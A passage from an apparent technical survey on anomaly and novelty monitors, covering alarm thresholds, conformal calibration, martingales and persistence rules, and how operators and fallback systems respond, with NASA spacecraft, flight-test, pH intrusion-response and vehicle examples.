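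The retrained monitor still detected both failures that occurred in the rain, but two are too few to show that its detection rate was unaffected. Stocco and Tonella warn that a car may behave acceptably in a situation the monitor should flag. Retraining would then teach the monitor to accept that situation, and it could miss similar ones in which the car fails.

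## Turning a novelty score into an alarm

Records of normal operation have gaps, so a state outside the record may still be normal. Engineers therefore allow some deviation and raise an alarm only when the novelty score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold detects more faults but raises more false alarms. To see how high normal scores can go, engineers score calibration data, which are normal data they kept out of the record.

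### Multiples of the standard deviation

According to Iverson and colleagues, users of IMS, NASA's box-based monitor, have mostly set the threshold from simple statistics of these scores, for example at twice their standard deviation.

The right multiple depends on how the scores are distributed. On a bell curve, about 0.13% of scores lie more than three standard deviations above the average. But novelty scores of normal states tend to be close to zero, with a few much larger ones. On an exponential curve, which has roughly that shape, 1.8% of scores lie more than three standard deviations above the average, nearly 14 times as many. Iverson and colleagues warn that the threshold can change drastically from one data set to another.

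### The curve of detections against false alarms

For the Ares I-X test rocket, Iverson and colleagues planned to use a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve instead, which plots the share of faulty examples that score above each possible threshold against the share of normal examples that do. Suppose a threshold of 2 flags 90% of faulty examples and 1% of normal ones, while a threshold of 4 flags 60% and 0.1%. Engineers who can tolerate a 1% false-alarm rate would choose 2.

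Normal data give only the false-alarm rates. Measuring the detection rates requires examples of faults, which the team created by inserting simulated faults into Space Shuttle data.

Even then, counting each flight as one example left too few faults for a reliable curve, so the team planned to count each moment separately. This gives many more examples, but they aren't independent. A single ten-minute leak, sampled once a second, adds 600 faulty examples that a monitor will probably catch or miss together. The results may also depend on how realistic the simulated faults are. Martin and colleagues therefore tested both simple simulations and ones based on the equipment's physics.

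The curve doesn't depend on how common faults are. Iverson and colleagues consider this an advantage, because normal examples usually far outnumber faulty ones. But it also means the curve can't show what share of alarms will be false.

### The share of alarms that matter

Suppose a monitor checks a system once a second, or 86,400 times a day. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it raises about 86 false alarms a day. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) uses the same rate on data sampled every ten seconds and gives an expected rate of about one false alarm every three hours.

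Now suppose that a real fault occurs once every 30 days and lasts ten minutes, and that the monitor flags 90% of the seconds in it. Over the 30 days, the monitor flags 540 faulty seconds and about 2,592 normal ones, so only 17% of the flagged seconds belong to a fault. In general,

share of alarms that matter = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f),

where p is the share of time in which a fault is present, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate.

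Detecting every second of the fault would raise the share of alarms that are correct only from 17% to 19%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate by 90% would raise it to 68%.

The result looks worse if operators count each fault as one alarm. If the false alarms come one at a time, only about one alarm in 2,600 is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag only one normal second in 2.6 million.

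### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration converts a novelty score into a p-value, which shows how unusual the score is compared with the calibration data. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe the standard method. Engineers build the record from one part of the normal data, then use it to score n calibration examples. For each new state, the monitor calculates

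p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the new score) / (n + 1).

If four of 999 calibration scores are at least as large as the new one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. The monitor raises an alarm if p is at or below a chosen level α.

This guarantees that a normal state causes an alarm with probability at most α, provided that the calibration scores and the new score are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the scores is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it is in the top five at most 0.5% of the time.

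The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed novelties. It holds however good or bad the score is, so even a score chosen at random would satisfy it while detecting nothing useful.

With n calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). With 99 examples it is 0.01, so a monitor with α set to 0.001 could never raise an alarm. It would need at least 999 examples. The calibration examples must also be separate from the training data. IMS gives all its training readings a score of zero, so if engineers calibrated on them, every new reading outside the boxes would get the smallest possible p-value.

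The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected, while a real monitor uses just one. With 999 examples and α at 0.001, the monitor raises an alarm whenever a score exceeds the highest calibration score. If that highest score is low, the monitor raises too many false alarms for as long as it uses that set. About 14% of calibration sets would give more than twice the intended rate, or over 170 false alarms a day instead of 86. Hennhöfer and colleagues offer a correction that makes the limit hold for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, but the monitor then detects fewer anomalies.

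Engineers can also control the share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of m states from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

the k-th smallest p-value ≤ k·α / m.

It then flags the k states with the smallest p-values. Hennhöfer and colleagues tested this on a public Space Shuttle dataset, with a target of at most 20% false alarms among all alarms. They found 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of the alarms were false.

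This works less well for rare faults. If only one of 1,000 states is faulty and the target is 10%, its p-value must be 0.0001 or less, which requires at least 9,999 calibration examples. The procedure also needs all the p-values at once. Versions for live monitoring must classify each state before later p-values are available, which makes them more conservative.

### Accumulating evidence with a martingale

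A single p-value can reveal an isolated odd state. To detect a lasting change, a monitor can combine p-values over time in a martingale, a quantity that behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. It starts at 1, and its expected next value always equals its current value. A common version is the power martingale,

Mₙ = (ε·p₁^(ε−1)) × (ε·p₂^(ε−1)) × … × (ε·pₙ^(ε−1)),

where ε is a number between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, each p-value multiplies the total by 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one of 1 halves it.

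If the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be in normal operation, the multipliers average 1. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of a large total:

probability that M ever reaches λ ≤ 1/λ.

With λ = 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row at the start would multiply the total by 125 and trigger an alarm.

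However, the total usually shrinks in normal operation because many small losses outweigh a few large gains. With ε = 0.5, the total's natural logarithm falls by an average of about 0.19 per step. After 1,000 normal steps, a fault that produces p-values of 0.01 would typically take about 123 steps to trigger an alarm instead of three. After 10,000 normal steps, it would take about 1,200. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) proves that the delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change.

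One remedy is to stop the evidence from falling too low. Cai and Koutsoukos calculate a separate martingale value M for each camera image, from several reconstructions of it, and update a running sum:

S = max(0, previous S + M − δ).

The constant δ keeps the sum low in normal conditions. The sum can't fall below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't delay a later alarm. But Cai and Koutsoukos tune the alarm threshold on data, so the 1/λ limit no longer applies. The software by Hennhöfer and colleagues includes a restarting version that keeps the limit if the p-values meet its assumptions.

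### Why ordered sensor data break the guarantee

Sensor readings are rarely exchangeable, because each one resembles those just before it. Koutsoukos points out in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* that the martingale can keep rising on such data even if nothing is wrong.

Suppose a car passes an unusual but harmless building, and ten consecutive camera frames each get a p-value of 0.1. With ε = 0.5, the martingale rises to 98, just below an alarm threshold of 100. Yet all ten frames show the same building, so they contain little more evidence than one frame, and a single p-value of 0.1 is common.

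Koutsoukos restricts the martingale to a short sliding window, assuming that frames so close together differ mainly by random noise. This stops evidence from accumulating indefinitely, but it doesn't solve the problem of the building, because frames showing it can fill the whole window.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, measured how often overlapping data can cause false alarms. They used a martingale to monitor the errors of models that forecast the next 96 values of a data stream. Each error score covers 96 values, so two consecutive scores share 95 of them. In a simulation in which nothing changed, the martingale should have crossed its threshold in at most three of 60 runs on average. It crossed in two or three runs when every score used fresh data, but in 58 or 59 when the data overlapped.

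On recorded electricity, traffic and weather data, the martingale crossed the threshold in all 180 runs, while the limit would allow about nine. The runs reused five data streams, so they amount to far fewer than 180 independent tests, and some of the streams may have contained real changes. Still, the result shows that we can't assume the limit holds on real data.

Using only every 96th score removes the overlap. In the simulation, this restored the guarantee for a fixed scoring rule. On the recorded data, it reduced the share of test sequences that crossed the threshold from 63–67% to 3–4%, although Han and colleagues don't claim a guarantee there. But the monitor then receives new evidence only once every 96 steps.

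### Guarantees when conditions drift

Gradual changes such as wear or the seasons also break exchangeability, because old calibration scores no longer represent normal operation. Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, give each past score a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. The limit then becomes

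probability of a false alarm ≤ α + (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

Here dᵢ measures how much the probabilities of the whole sequence would change if the new score and past score i were swapped. It ranges from 0, when the swap makes no difference, to 1. If α is 0.001 and every dᵢ is 0.02, a large calibration set with full weights gives a limit of about 0.021, or 21 times the intended rate.

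Giving outdated scores lower weights reduces the extra term, but it also raises the smallest possible p-value to 1/(1 + the sum of the weights). If each score counts 1% less than the next newer one, the weights add up to at most 100, so no p-value can fall below about 0.01.

Engineers usually don't know the values of dᵢ, so they can't calculate the limit for their own system. Martinez Gil and colleagues instead adjust the weights so that past p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be in normal operation.

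A different type of weighting applies when the same normal conditions become more or less common. If a machine runs on more hot days than before, for example, the monitor gives more weight to calibration examples from hot days. This works only if the calibration data include hot days. *WATCH* (2025) extends this approach to martingales, and its limit on false alarms holds only if the assumptions behind the weights are correct.

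Adapting to drift can also hide a fault. Han and colleagues introduced a lasting change into their data, and the forecasting model that kept learning soon adjusted to it. A detector that monitored this model's errors raised no alarms within 960 steps in any of 45 runs. When the same detector monitored the original, unchanging model, it raised alarms in 28 of the 45 runs and in none of the matching runs without the change.

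*Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that a drastic change can leave the distribution of p-values unchanged even without adaptation. For example, a pump's pressure might normally vary equally above and below 10 bar, and the novelty score might be its distance from 10. If a fault then keeps the pressure above 10, but by the same amounts as before, the scores and p-values keep the same distribution, so the martingale doesn't respond.

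*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) tests whether the system's expected loss stays below a set limit at every step. This test doesn't require exchangeability, so the same kind of 1/λ guarantee holds even while conditions change. But the monitor needs to measure the loss, for example by checking how wrong each prediction was, and a novelty score doesn't show this.

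### Persistence rules

Many monitors combine evidence more simply, by raising an alarm only if abnormal scores persist. ATHMoS, for example, requires that a deviation also appear in neighbouring windows. Short delays can remove many alarms. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) cites an intensive care unit where a 14-second delay cut false alarms by 50% and a 19-second delay cut them by 67%.

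Korkmaz, Bicakci and Uzunay (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, use a persistence rule to monitor the network traffic of a small computer with a motion sensor. Their monitor produces a score every minute and raises an alert after three abnormal scores in a row. The alert clears after five normal scores in a row, provided at least 180 seconds have passed since it began. This clearing rule stops the alert from switching on and off repeatedly. The 180-second condition has no effect, however, because five normal scores take five minutes.

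Korkmaz and colleagues set the boundaries for individual scores at the 99th percentile of normal data, so about 1% of normal scores should cross them. In a test of 137 normal minutes, the monitor flagged four, or 2.92%. Four is too few for a precise estimate, but a rate above 1% is plausible because the final score is the highest of three, each with its own boundaries, which gives a normal minute several chances to cross one.

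At a false-positive rate of 2.92%, the monitor would flag about 42 normal minutes a day. If these flags were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 0.0292³, or about one in 40,000, so an alert that required three in a row would be falsely triggered roughly every four weeks.

Consecutive scores aren't independent, because each covers the latest four minutes of traffic. One odd minute affects four consecutive scores, so it can satisfy the three-score rule by itself. If every false alarm came in such a group of four, the monitor would raise about ten false alerts a day. A single odd minute could also account for all four flagged minutes in the test.

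Correlated errors don't always increase the number of separate alarms. *Advanced Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring* (2024) gives a satellite navigation example in which slowly changing noise makes a false alert at a given moment less than a sixth as likely as the usual calculation for independent noise suggests. But slowly changing noise also tends to keep a score above the threshold once it gets there, and a persistence rule doesn't filter out these long excursions.

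Engineers can avoid the assumption of independence by measuring the false-alarm rate directly. *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018) describes running a long attack-free simulation at many thresholds, recording the rate for each, and choosing a threshold from the resulting table. This also works for a complete persistence rule if the simulation reproduces the correlations in the real data.

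Waiting for a third abnormal score delays the alarm. Korkmaz and colleagues ran 24 attacks of two minutes each. If an attack starts exactly on the minute, the third abnormal score arrives three minutes later, a minute after the attack has ended. The monitor can still detect the attack because each score covers four minutes. Disconnecting the device then takes about a third of a second. This delay may be acceptable for an infected device that will attack again, but it is too long to stop a brief attack.

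The delay is much longer for weak faults. If each score during a fault has a 90% chance of being abnormal, independently of the others, an alarm that needs three abnormal scores in a row takes 3.7 scores on average to sound. If the chance is 50%, it takes 14, compared with two for an alarm that needs only one abnormal score. A rule that accepts three abnormal scores out of the last five would be faster but would raise more false alarms. In *Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems*, Adnan, Izadi and Chen calculate such delays and propose a way to balance them against false and missed alarms.

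### Calibrating on unsafe runs

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal calibration to limit missed warnings instead of false alarms. The monitor is meant to tell a test pilot when to abort a manoeuvre. In the paper's example, the pilot pushes the rudder one way and then the other, for a second each, and the flight becomes unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g.

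The exact behaviour of a new aircraft is uncertain, so the team simulated many versions of it until they had 50 unsafe runs. The monitor works as follows:

1. It uses the last three measurements to predict the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead.
2. It calculates the squared distance from this prediction to the nearest unsafe example and subtracts the squared distance to the nearest safe one. A low score therefore indicates danger.
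3. It compares the score with those of the 50 unsafe runs and warns the pilot if the score is at or below a threshold.

To miss at most 10% of unsafe runs, the team sets the threshold at the 46th lowest of the 50 scores. The p-value has the opposite meaning from a novelty monitor's, since a high value means that the state resembles the unsafe runs and the pilot should abort. With 50 unsafe runs, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is one in 51, or about 2%.

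Feldman and colleagues built the monitor ten times from different simulated data and tested it on 500 further runs. The share of unsafe runs that received no warning at least 0.25 seconds ahead stayed below the chosen limit, and the monitor still raised few false alarms. A simpler score, which used only the predicted sideways acceleration, did at least as well. But that score requires a known safety limit that the monitor can check during flight, whereas the distance score needs only examples labeled safe or unsafe.

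All the tests were simulations, and 0.25 seconds is barely enough time for a pilot to react. The guarantee also assumes that the real aircraft behaves like one of the simulated versions. A novelty monitor can't guarantee a similar limit on missed faults, because normal data don't show how faulty states would score. But it may detect a fault that nobody thought to simulate, which the flight-test guarantee doesn't cover.

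## How operators and other parts of the system use the alarm

An alarm is useful only if a person or program can act on it. Spacecraft operators often have hours to investigate, so they can tolerate some false alarms. A program that must react within a second can't wait for a person to check the alarm, and a wrong reaction may do more harm than the fault.

### The space station's gyroscopes

The International Space Station uses four large gyroscopes to control its orientation without burning propellant. According to *Space Station Control Moment Gyroscope Lessons Learned*, they are expected to last about ten years, but one failed after about 1.3 years and another began to behave abnormally after about six. Flight controllers on the ground wanted earlier signs of wear, so NASA installed its box-based monitor, IMS, on their console.

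The monitor tracks 13 values for each gyroscope. Nine are measured directly, such as vibration, bearing temperature, rotation speed and electrical current, and four are calculated from those measurements, such as how fast the temperatures are changing. Each gyroscope has its own record, because no two behave exactly alike. In *Data Mining Applications for Space Mission Operations System Health Monitoring*, Iverson reports using ten months of data for three of the gyroscopes and seven months for the fourth, which was newly installed.

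Once a second, IMS compares the latest values with the record and calculates the total deviation and each value's share of it. The console plots the total and alerts the flight controllers if it becomes large. IMS cannot command the gyroscopes. The alert lets ground controllers know that "something is different", Iverson told Satellite Today (2007), so that they can analyse the situation and take preventive measures.

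A false alarm takes up some of the flight controllers' time. Even if it led them to shut down a healthy gyroscope, the others could probably keep the station steady, as they did when one failed in 2002.

Iverson tested IMS on archived data from that failure, using a record built from one earlier month of data. The score began to rise more than 14 hours before the gyroscope failed. Most of the deviation came from vibration and some from the electrical current, which fits the actual fault, a damaged bearing. But Iverson knew about the failure in advance, and the test doesn't show how often the score would have risen in an ordinary month.

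In January 2007, a bubble of ammonia gas formed in the station's cooling system. Flight controllers noticed the symptoms on the morning of 9 January. When Iverson later replayed the data, using a record of 185 earlier days, IMS showed the first signs near the end of 2 January. It also produced a large spike on 6 January because flight controllers had changed a temperature setting. IMS had no information about that command, but the controllers did, so they could have dismissed the alarm immediately. The bubble dissolved without seriously affecting the cooling, so the earlier warning would have changed little.

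There is less evidence from live use. NASA's *Inductive System Monitors Tasks* (2008) reports that IMS found several minor anomalies in live gyroscope data during laboratory tests. It also found real engine anomalies and simulated failures during 25 test flights of an F/A-18. The article gives no count of false alarms.

The people who used the monitor evidently found it helpful. NASA's *AMISS Certified for ISS* describes a general version that can monitor any set of the station's measurements. In archived data, it detected that a rotation sensor unit was deteriorating several months before NASA took the unit out of service. Flight controllers then asked for a live version. Boeing's thermal engineers also requested the software after a flight controller demonstrated it to them, according to NASA's *IMS Released to JSC MER*.

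For the cooling system, NASA built one record for each major subsystem and one for each complete cooling loop. If only the loop's record raises an alarm, flight controllers have reason to suspect a problem in how the subsystems interact. Iverson and colleagues report that this version had run continuously since its certification in June 2009. Engineers regularly updated the records because new modules and a larger crew changed how the cooling system operated.

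### What people do with many alarms

After the Columbia accident, NASA fitted 132 vibration sensors along the front edges of each Shuttle's wings. Analysts had 24 to 48 hours after launch to find possible impacts, so that the crew could inspect those places with cameras on the robotic arm. The analysts looked for unusual peaks on graphs of the vibration, and IMS scanned the same data to help them decide where to look.

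Iverson compared the two methods on the STS-115 launch:

| Analysts' category | Events found by analysts | Also flagged by IMS |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 6 | 6 |
| Probable | 23 | 18 |
| Questionable | 2 | 2 |
| Not listed by analysts | 0 | 308 |

IMS flagged 334 events, including 26 of the 31 that the analysts identified. That would be far too many to inspect by camera, but most of the extra events were vibrations that shook the whole vehicle, which analysts could rule out. The team later wrote a program to remove these automatically. To check a remaining event, the analysts downloaded half a second of detailed data from the affected sensor. On the three launches where NASA used these tools, all the possible impacts turned out to be harmless.

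Context from neighbouring sensors made a long list of alarms manageable. Knowing how much each measurement contributed to the deviation may also help people judge an alarm, but Iverson and colleagues don't report testing whether this helps flight controllers diagnose faults faster or more accurately.

In computer security, Forrest and colleagues report that most anomaly detectors raise more alerts than users or administrators can easily handle. The problem gets worse when an organisation runs many copies of the same system. *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays* (Somayaji and Forrest, 2000) describes detectors as a burden on administrators, who have to analyse almost every anomaly. These are developers' observations rather than experiments on operators, so they don't show how many false alarms it takes before people start to ignore real ones.

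An alarm must also reach the right people. In NASA's 2011 habitat test, the operators were watching ordinary telemetry and learned about the network failure only when someone told them what IMS had detected.

### Engineers' feedback on ATHMoS

Satellite engineers at the German Aerospace Center can correct ATHMoS, the monitor that checks satellite data once a day. Its web interface shows each novelty on a plot and in a table, with the monitor's classification, the engineers' labels and comments, and references to any related anomaly reports. An engineer who sees a familiar event can therefore check what colleagues concluded last time.

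If the novelty came from something harmless, such as a planned manoeuvre, the engineer relabels it as nominal. Someone must verify the new label by hand before it affects the monitor. ATHMoS then includes the data in its next nightly and weekly retraining.

For events too rare to change the model, Helmsauer and colleagues are developing a program that compares each new detection with earlier relabelled ones and suppresses it if it is very similar to one of them. This could work after only a few examples, but it would make a wrong label more dangerous, because the program might suppress a later fault that looks the same. The team also plans to let engineers mark anomalies that ATHMoS missed, so that these stay out of future training data.

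Relabelling can't correct a flaw in the method. Engineers report these flaws on an internal wiki, where they can quickly post a screenshot of a strange detection or a missed anomaly. They discuss recurring problems with the developers at regular meetings and decide together what to change. Before a change goes into service, an automated test runs different settings on samples of real and artificial telemetry and reports the results.

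For larger changes, the team plans to run a second copy of the entire system beside the first. Engineers could then compare the alarms from both versions on live data and keep the old version as a backup after switching.

This feedback led to the new smoothing method for periodic signals and the separate treatment of counters. Helmsauer and colleagues report large reductions in false alarms for both, but they show these only in example plots and don't give overall false-alarm rates before and after the changes. The remaining problem is what they call "mathematically novel but operationally irrelevant detections".

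### Diagnosis and recovery software for TacSat-3

A crew far from Earth may have to deal with a fault before advice can arrive from the ground. NASA therefore combined IMS with software that diagnoses faults and recommends a response, in an experiment based on the US Air Force satellite TacSat-3. Iverson and colleagues describe three programs with different tasks:

1. IMS receives the satellite's measurements and detects unusual states.
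2. TEAMS-RT uses a model of the satellite to work out which component has probably failed.
3. SHINE applies written rules to the data and recommends a way to recover.

The recommendation can go to people, who decide whether to follow it (an "open loop"), or to the satellite's own software, which can act on it (a "closed loop").

In *General Purpose Data-Driven Monitoring for Space Operations*, Iverson, Martin and colleagues planned to upload the programs after launch and run them in an open loop first. They would test the closed loop only after the satellite's mission had ended, when a mistaken command could do the least damage. In the work Iverson and colleagues later reported, the programs ran on flight-like computers on the ground, where they used test data from the satellite to monitor ten major components and produce a diagnosis every five seconds. This showed that the programs could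 work together at a useful speed, but not that they could safely control a satellite.

A false alarm in the open loop wastes the operators' time, but in the closed loop it might cause the software to shut down or reconfigure a component that is working properly. The diagnosis provides some protection, since the software is less likely to act on a state that matches no known fault. But a real fault missing from the model would also match no known fault, and the software has no ready-made recovery for it, so a person still has to decide what to do.

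### Slowing a suspicious program

Some attacks on a computer take only seconds, too little time for an administrator to respond. Somayaji and Forrest built a system called pH that slows a program down when it makes unusual system calls. To recognise them, it uses recorded pairs of calls, as the 1996 version of Forrest's method did. It then counts how many of the last 128 calls were unusual. If this count n is at least 1, every call has to wait for

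delay = c × 2ⁿ,

where c is a setting chosen by the administrator. In the experiments, c was 0.04 seconds, which gives these delays:

| Unusual calls among the last 128 | Delay for each call |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 seconds |
| 4 | 0.64 seconds |
| 10 | 41 seconds |
| 15 | 22 minutes |
| 18 | 2.9 hours |

A user would hardly notice the delay from one unusual call, but a cluster of such calls practically stops the program. Long delays can also make network connections time out, which cuts off a remote attacker.

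The system can also refuse to let a suspicious program start another program. Somayaji and Forrest tested both responses on three attacks that give an intruder full control of the computer:

| Attack | Delays only | Refusal to start another program |
|---|---|---|
| Secret password built into a login server | Intruder gets in, but the connection is slow | Stops the attack |
| Memory overflow in the login server | Intruder gets in, but each call takes an extra 0.64 seconds | Stops the attack |
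| Flaw in the operating system, exploited through sendmail | Stops the attack with delays of at least two hours | No effect |

Refusal failed against the third attack because sendmail created a file that the intruder could run later, rather than starting the intruder's program directly. Delays worked better here because the attack produced many more unusual calls, with 47 in a single process. The two responses therefore complement each other, though three attacks are too few to show how often the combination would fail.

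False alarms caused trouble when the researchers ran pH on their own computers. pH slowed small programs such as a clock and a battery monitor, whose behaviour changed when the user moved windows around. More seriously, it sometimes delayed the program that controls the display, and this could freeze the user's entire session. Starting and stopping the display program a few times during training prevented most of these problems.

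Users can cancel a delay by hand. pH also accepts a program's new behaviour automatically once the total number of unusual calls passes a set limit. A low limit reduces false alarms on a newly installed system but could cause pH to accept an attack, so Somayaji and Forrest recommend raising the limit to at least 20 once the system has settled. If more than 12 of a program's last 128 calls are unusual, pH discards the new data it has collected for that program's record, because they may contain an attack.

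An attacker could also exploit the response by provoking unusual but harmless behaviour until pH slows an important service. Even so, Forrest and colleagues prefer gradual responses to drastic ones such as shutting down a computer, which they consider unacceptable if there is even a small chance of a mistake. They describe a commercial product, Primary Response, that compromised by blocking unusual calls that changed files, because most programs handle failures of these calls better than failures of other calls.

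### Switching to a simpler controller

A moving vehicle can't wait several minutes for its next steering command, so another program has to take over if the monitor flags the steering program as unreliable. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) describes such a design for a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centre line and whether it is pointing in the right direction.

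A monitor called R2U2 receives the network's estimates, signals from the rest of the aircraft and, where available, more reliable data such as the pilot's inputs. It checks these against written rules, for example that a heading error above 10 degrees must not persist for more than ten seconds, and typically updates its result once or ten times a second. If it detects a serious problem, a switch disconnects the network and connects a fallback controller. A novelty alarm could operate the same switch.

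The simplest fallback that He and colleagues mention is dead reckoning, which estimates the aircraft's position from its last known position, speed and direction. Dead reckoning still works if an insect covers the camera, when a simpler program that used the same camera would not help. Its errors grow with time, so it is suitable only for a short period. The aircraft could also stop and contact a remote operator.

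*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains why engineers use simpler programs to check a neural network and replace it if necessary. Engineers can't understand a neural network well enough to show that it will almost never fail, but they can show this more easily for a simple, conventional controller. However, the checking program may also need AI to recognise its surroundings, such as other vehicles on the road, and it may then need a still simpler check of its own.

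A false alarm makes the aircraft stop or use a less capable controller unnecessarily. This does little harm on an empty taxiway, but stopping on a runway where another aircraft is about to land could cause an accident.

### Calling a slower reasoning program

A monitor can also call a slower, more capable program to work out what has happened. Suppose a car's software predicts where each nearby object will appear in the next camera image. Small errors are normal, and the software corrects its estimates. But if a pedestrian suddenly disappears from the images, the monitor calls the slower program and passes it the failed prediction, the recent images and data from other sensors. The program then determines whether the camera has failed, a parked van is hiding the pedestrian, or the pedestrian has left the road.

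If the alarm was false, the slower program can find that nothing is wrong and let the car continue. The main drawback is the delay, because a car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second. The car should probably slow down while the program runs. The program may also select the wrong explanation, which is especially dangerous if it wrongly infers that the pedestrian has gone.

Spacecraft often allow more time for this kind of reasoning. *Integrating Planning, Diagnosis, and Execution for Vehicle Systems Management* (Aaseng, Do and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype for Gateway, a NASA spacecraft designed to operate with or without a crew. When the fault management system detects a problem, a planning program can produce a new plan. The test cases involve an engine manoeuvre that can fail at different times, and a new plan is useful because a failure before the engine starts leaves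 different options from a failure halfway through.

Somayaji and Forrest point out that when pH slows a suspicious program, the delay also leaves time for a more thorough analysis, which would take too long to run on every system call.

### Matching the response to the situation

The right response to an alarm depends on how quickly the danger develops, whether the action can be reversed, and whether the system has a safe state to move to.

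| Response | Time before it takes effect | Cost of a false alarm | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person investigates | Minutes to days | Staff time | A system that can safely continue in the meantime |
| Software diagnoses the fault and starts a recovery | Seconds to minutes | A healthy part may be shut down | A model that includes the fault |
| The monitor slows a program | Less than a second | Delays, lost connections or a frozen screen | A task that can wait |
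| A simpler controller takes over | About a second or less | Poorer performance | A fallback that doesn't share the fault |
| The machine stops | Seconds | Lost time | A safe place to stop |

Bloomfield and Rushby classify a train that halts after a failure as an example of a safe failure. A parked robot is even easier to keep safe, because it only has to stay where it is. A robot arm holding a heavy object may need to put it down first. The safe response can also change during a single trip. An aircraft can stop while it is taxiing, but in flight it needs a controller that can keep it flying until a pilot takes over or it lands.

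The alarm threshold can be lower when the response causes little disruption and is easy to reverse. Suppose a warehouse robot has 40 false alarms a day. If it slows down for each one and loses five seconds, the delays total just over three minutes a day, but if it stops each time and waits 15 minutes for a technician, they total ten hours. Engineers could therefore have the robot slow down at a moderately high novelty score and stop only at a very high one.

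The same choice arises with AI agents. Pausing an agent does little harm if it can later continue from the same point, but pausing it doesn't undo an email or a payment it has already sent, so the alarm must come before such an action.

Referring alarms to a person might create a lot of work. Cho and colleagues built a monitor for agents that keep repeating the same steps. At the looser of its two thresholds, it would have referred about 330 of roughly 400 coding runs, leaving a reviewer to examine most of the agent's work. They tested the monitor only on recorded runs and didn't pause an agent.

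## Gaps and errors in the record of normal operation

A novelty monitor detects whether a state is new, but its users want to know whether the state is safe. The two can combine in four ways:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | No alarm, correct | No alarm, wrong |
| New | Alarm, unnecessary | Alarm, correct |

The table leaves out errors in recognising new states, which autoencoders, for example, sometimes make. Even without those errors, a monitor would be wrong in two of the four cases. A better threshold can't fix this, because no threshold catches an unsafe state that matches the record exactly, and one high enough to accept every harmless novelty would also accept dangerous ones.

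### Familiar but unsafe states

Kotowski and colleagues count a satellite reset as normal if controllers commanded it and as an anomaly if they didn't. Both kinds may look the same in the telemetry. If the record includes a commanded reset and the state vector leaves out the commands, the monitor will accept an uncommanded one. Engineers could add commands to the vector, but they would have to choose carefully which ones. The two missions in the benchmark used 821 different commands, which ran more than 3.5 million times, and only a small fraction of these relate directly to the marked events.

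A fault may also barely affect the measurements. In 2002, a warning of metal chips in the oil led engineers to remove a Super Puma helicopter's main gearbox, and they found a large crack in one of its gears, the bevel pinion. The helicopter's vibration monitoring had raised no alert, according to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Intelligent Management of Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring Data* (2012). The oil warning was lucky, because this type of crack doesn't normally release metal. The monitoring system used alert thresholds rather than a learned record, and some of its vibration measures had shown a trend. A learned record might have revealed the crack, but only if the trend took the readings outside what the record accepted.

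An attacker may also imitate recorded behaviour.

### New but safe states

A monitor can flag healthy operation that its training data doesn't cover, as happened in a test on NASA's experimental rocket motor. *Inductive monitoring system constructed from nominal system data* describes 15 test firings in which the oxygen supply had no significant anomalies. Nine used a large opening to feed oxygen into the combustion chamber, and six used a smaller one. The engineers trained the monitor only on large-opening firings, and it flagged the small-opening ones soon after the oxygen valve opened. They counted this as a success because they were using the smaller opening to simulate a fault, but in service all of those alarms would have been false.

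Some monitors raise false alarms because the record leaves out timing. A compressor produces a burst of vibration in every cycle, and a monitor that treats each reading separately may flag the peaks. Witulska, Barszcz and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models*, add a second check to such a monitor. They calculate the usual range of readings at each point in the cycle from normal data, and cancel an alarm if the reading is within the range for that point. This removes false alarms, but the second check covers only readings that the first has flagged. The monitor may therefore still miss a reading that is common at the peak but wrong between peaks.

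### Hidden faults in the training data

The CAA's researchers concluded that any archive of helicopter vibration data must contain unknown anomalies. Repair workshops often don't report what they found in a gearbox, and faulty instruments can go unnoticed. For one vibration measure, data from two gearboxes differed so much from the rest that they dominated the plot for the whole fleet, and the researchers suspected instrument faults. If a record of normal operation includes such readings, the monitor will treat similar readings from other gearboxes as normal.

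The researchers' program tries to clean the data automatically. It fits a mixture of bell curves, each describing a cluster of readings, and then deletes clusters that appear unrepresentative of normal behaviour.

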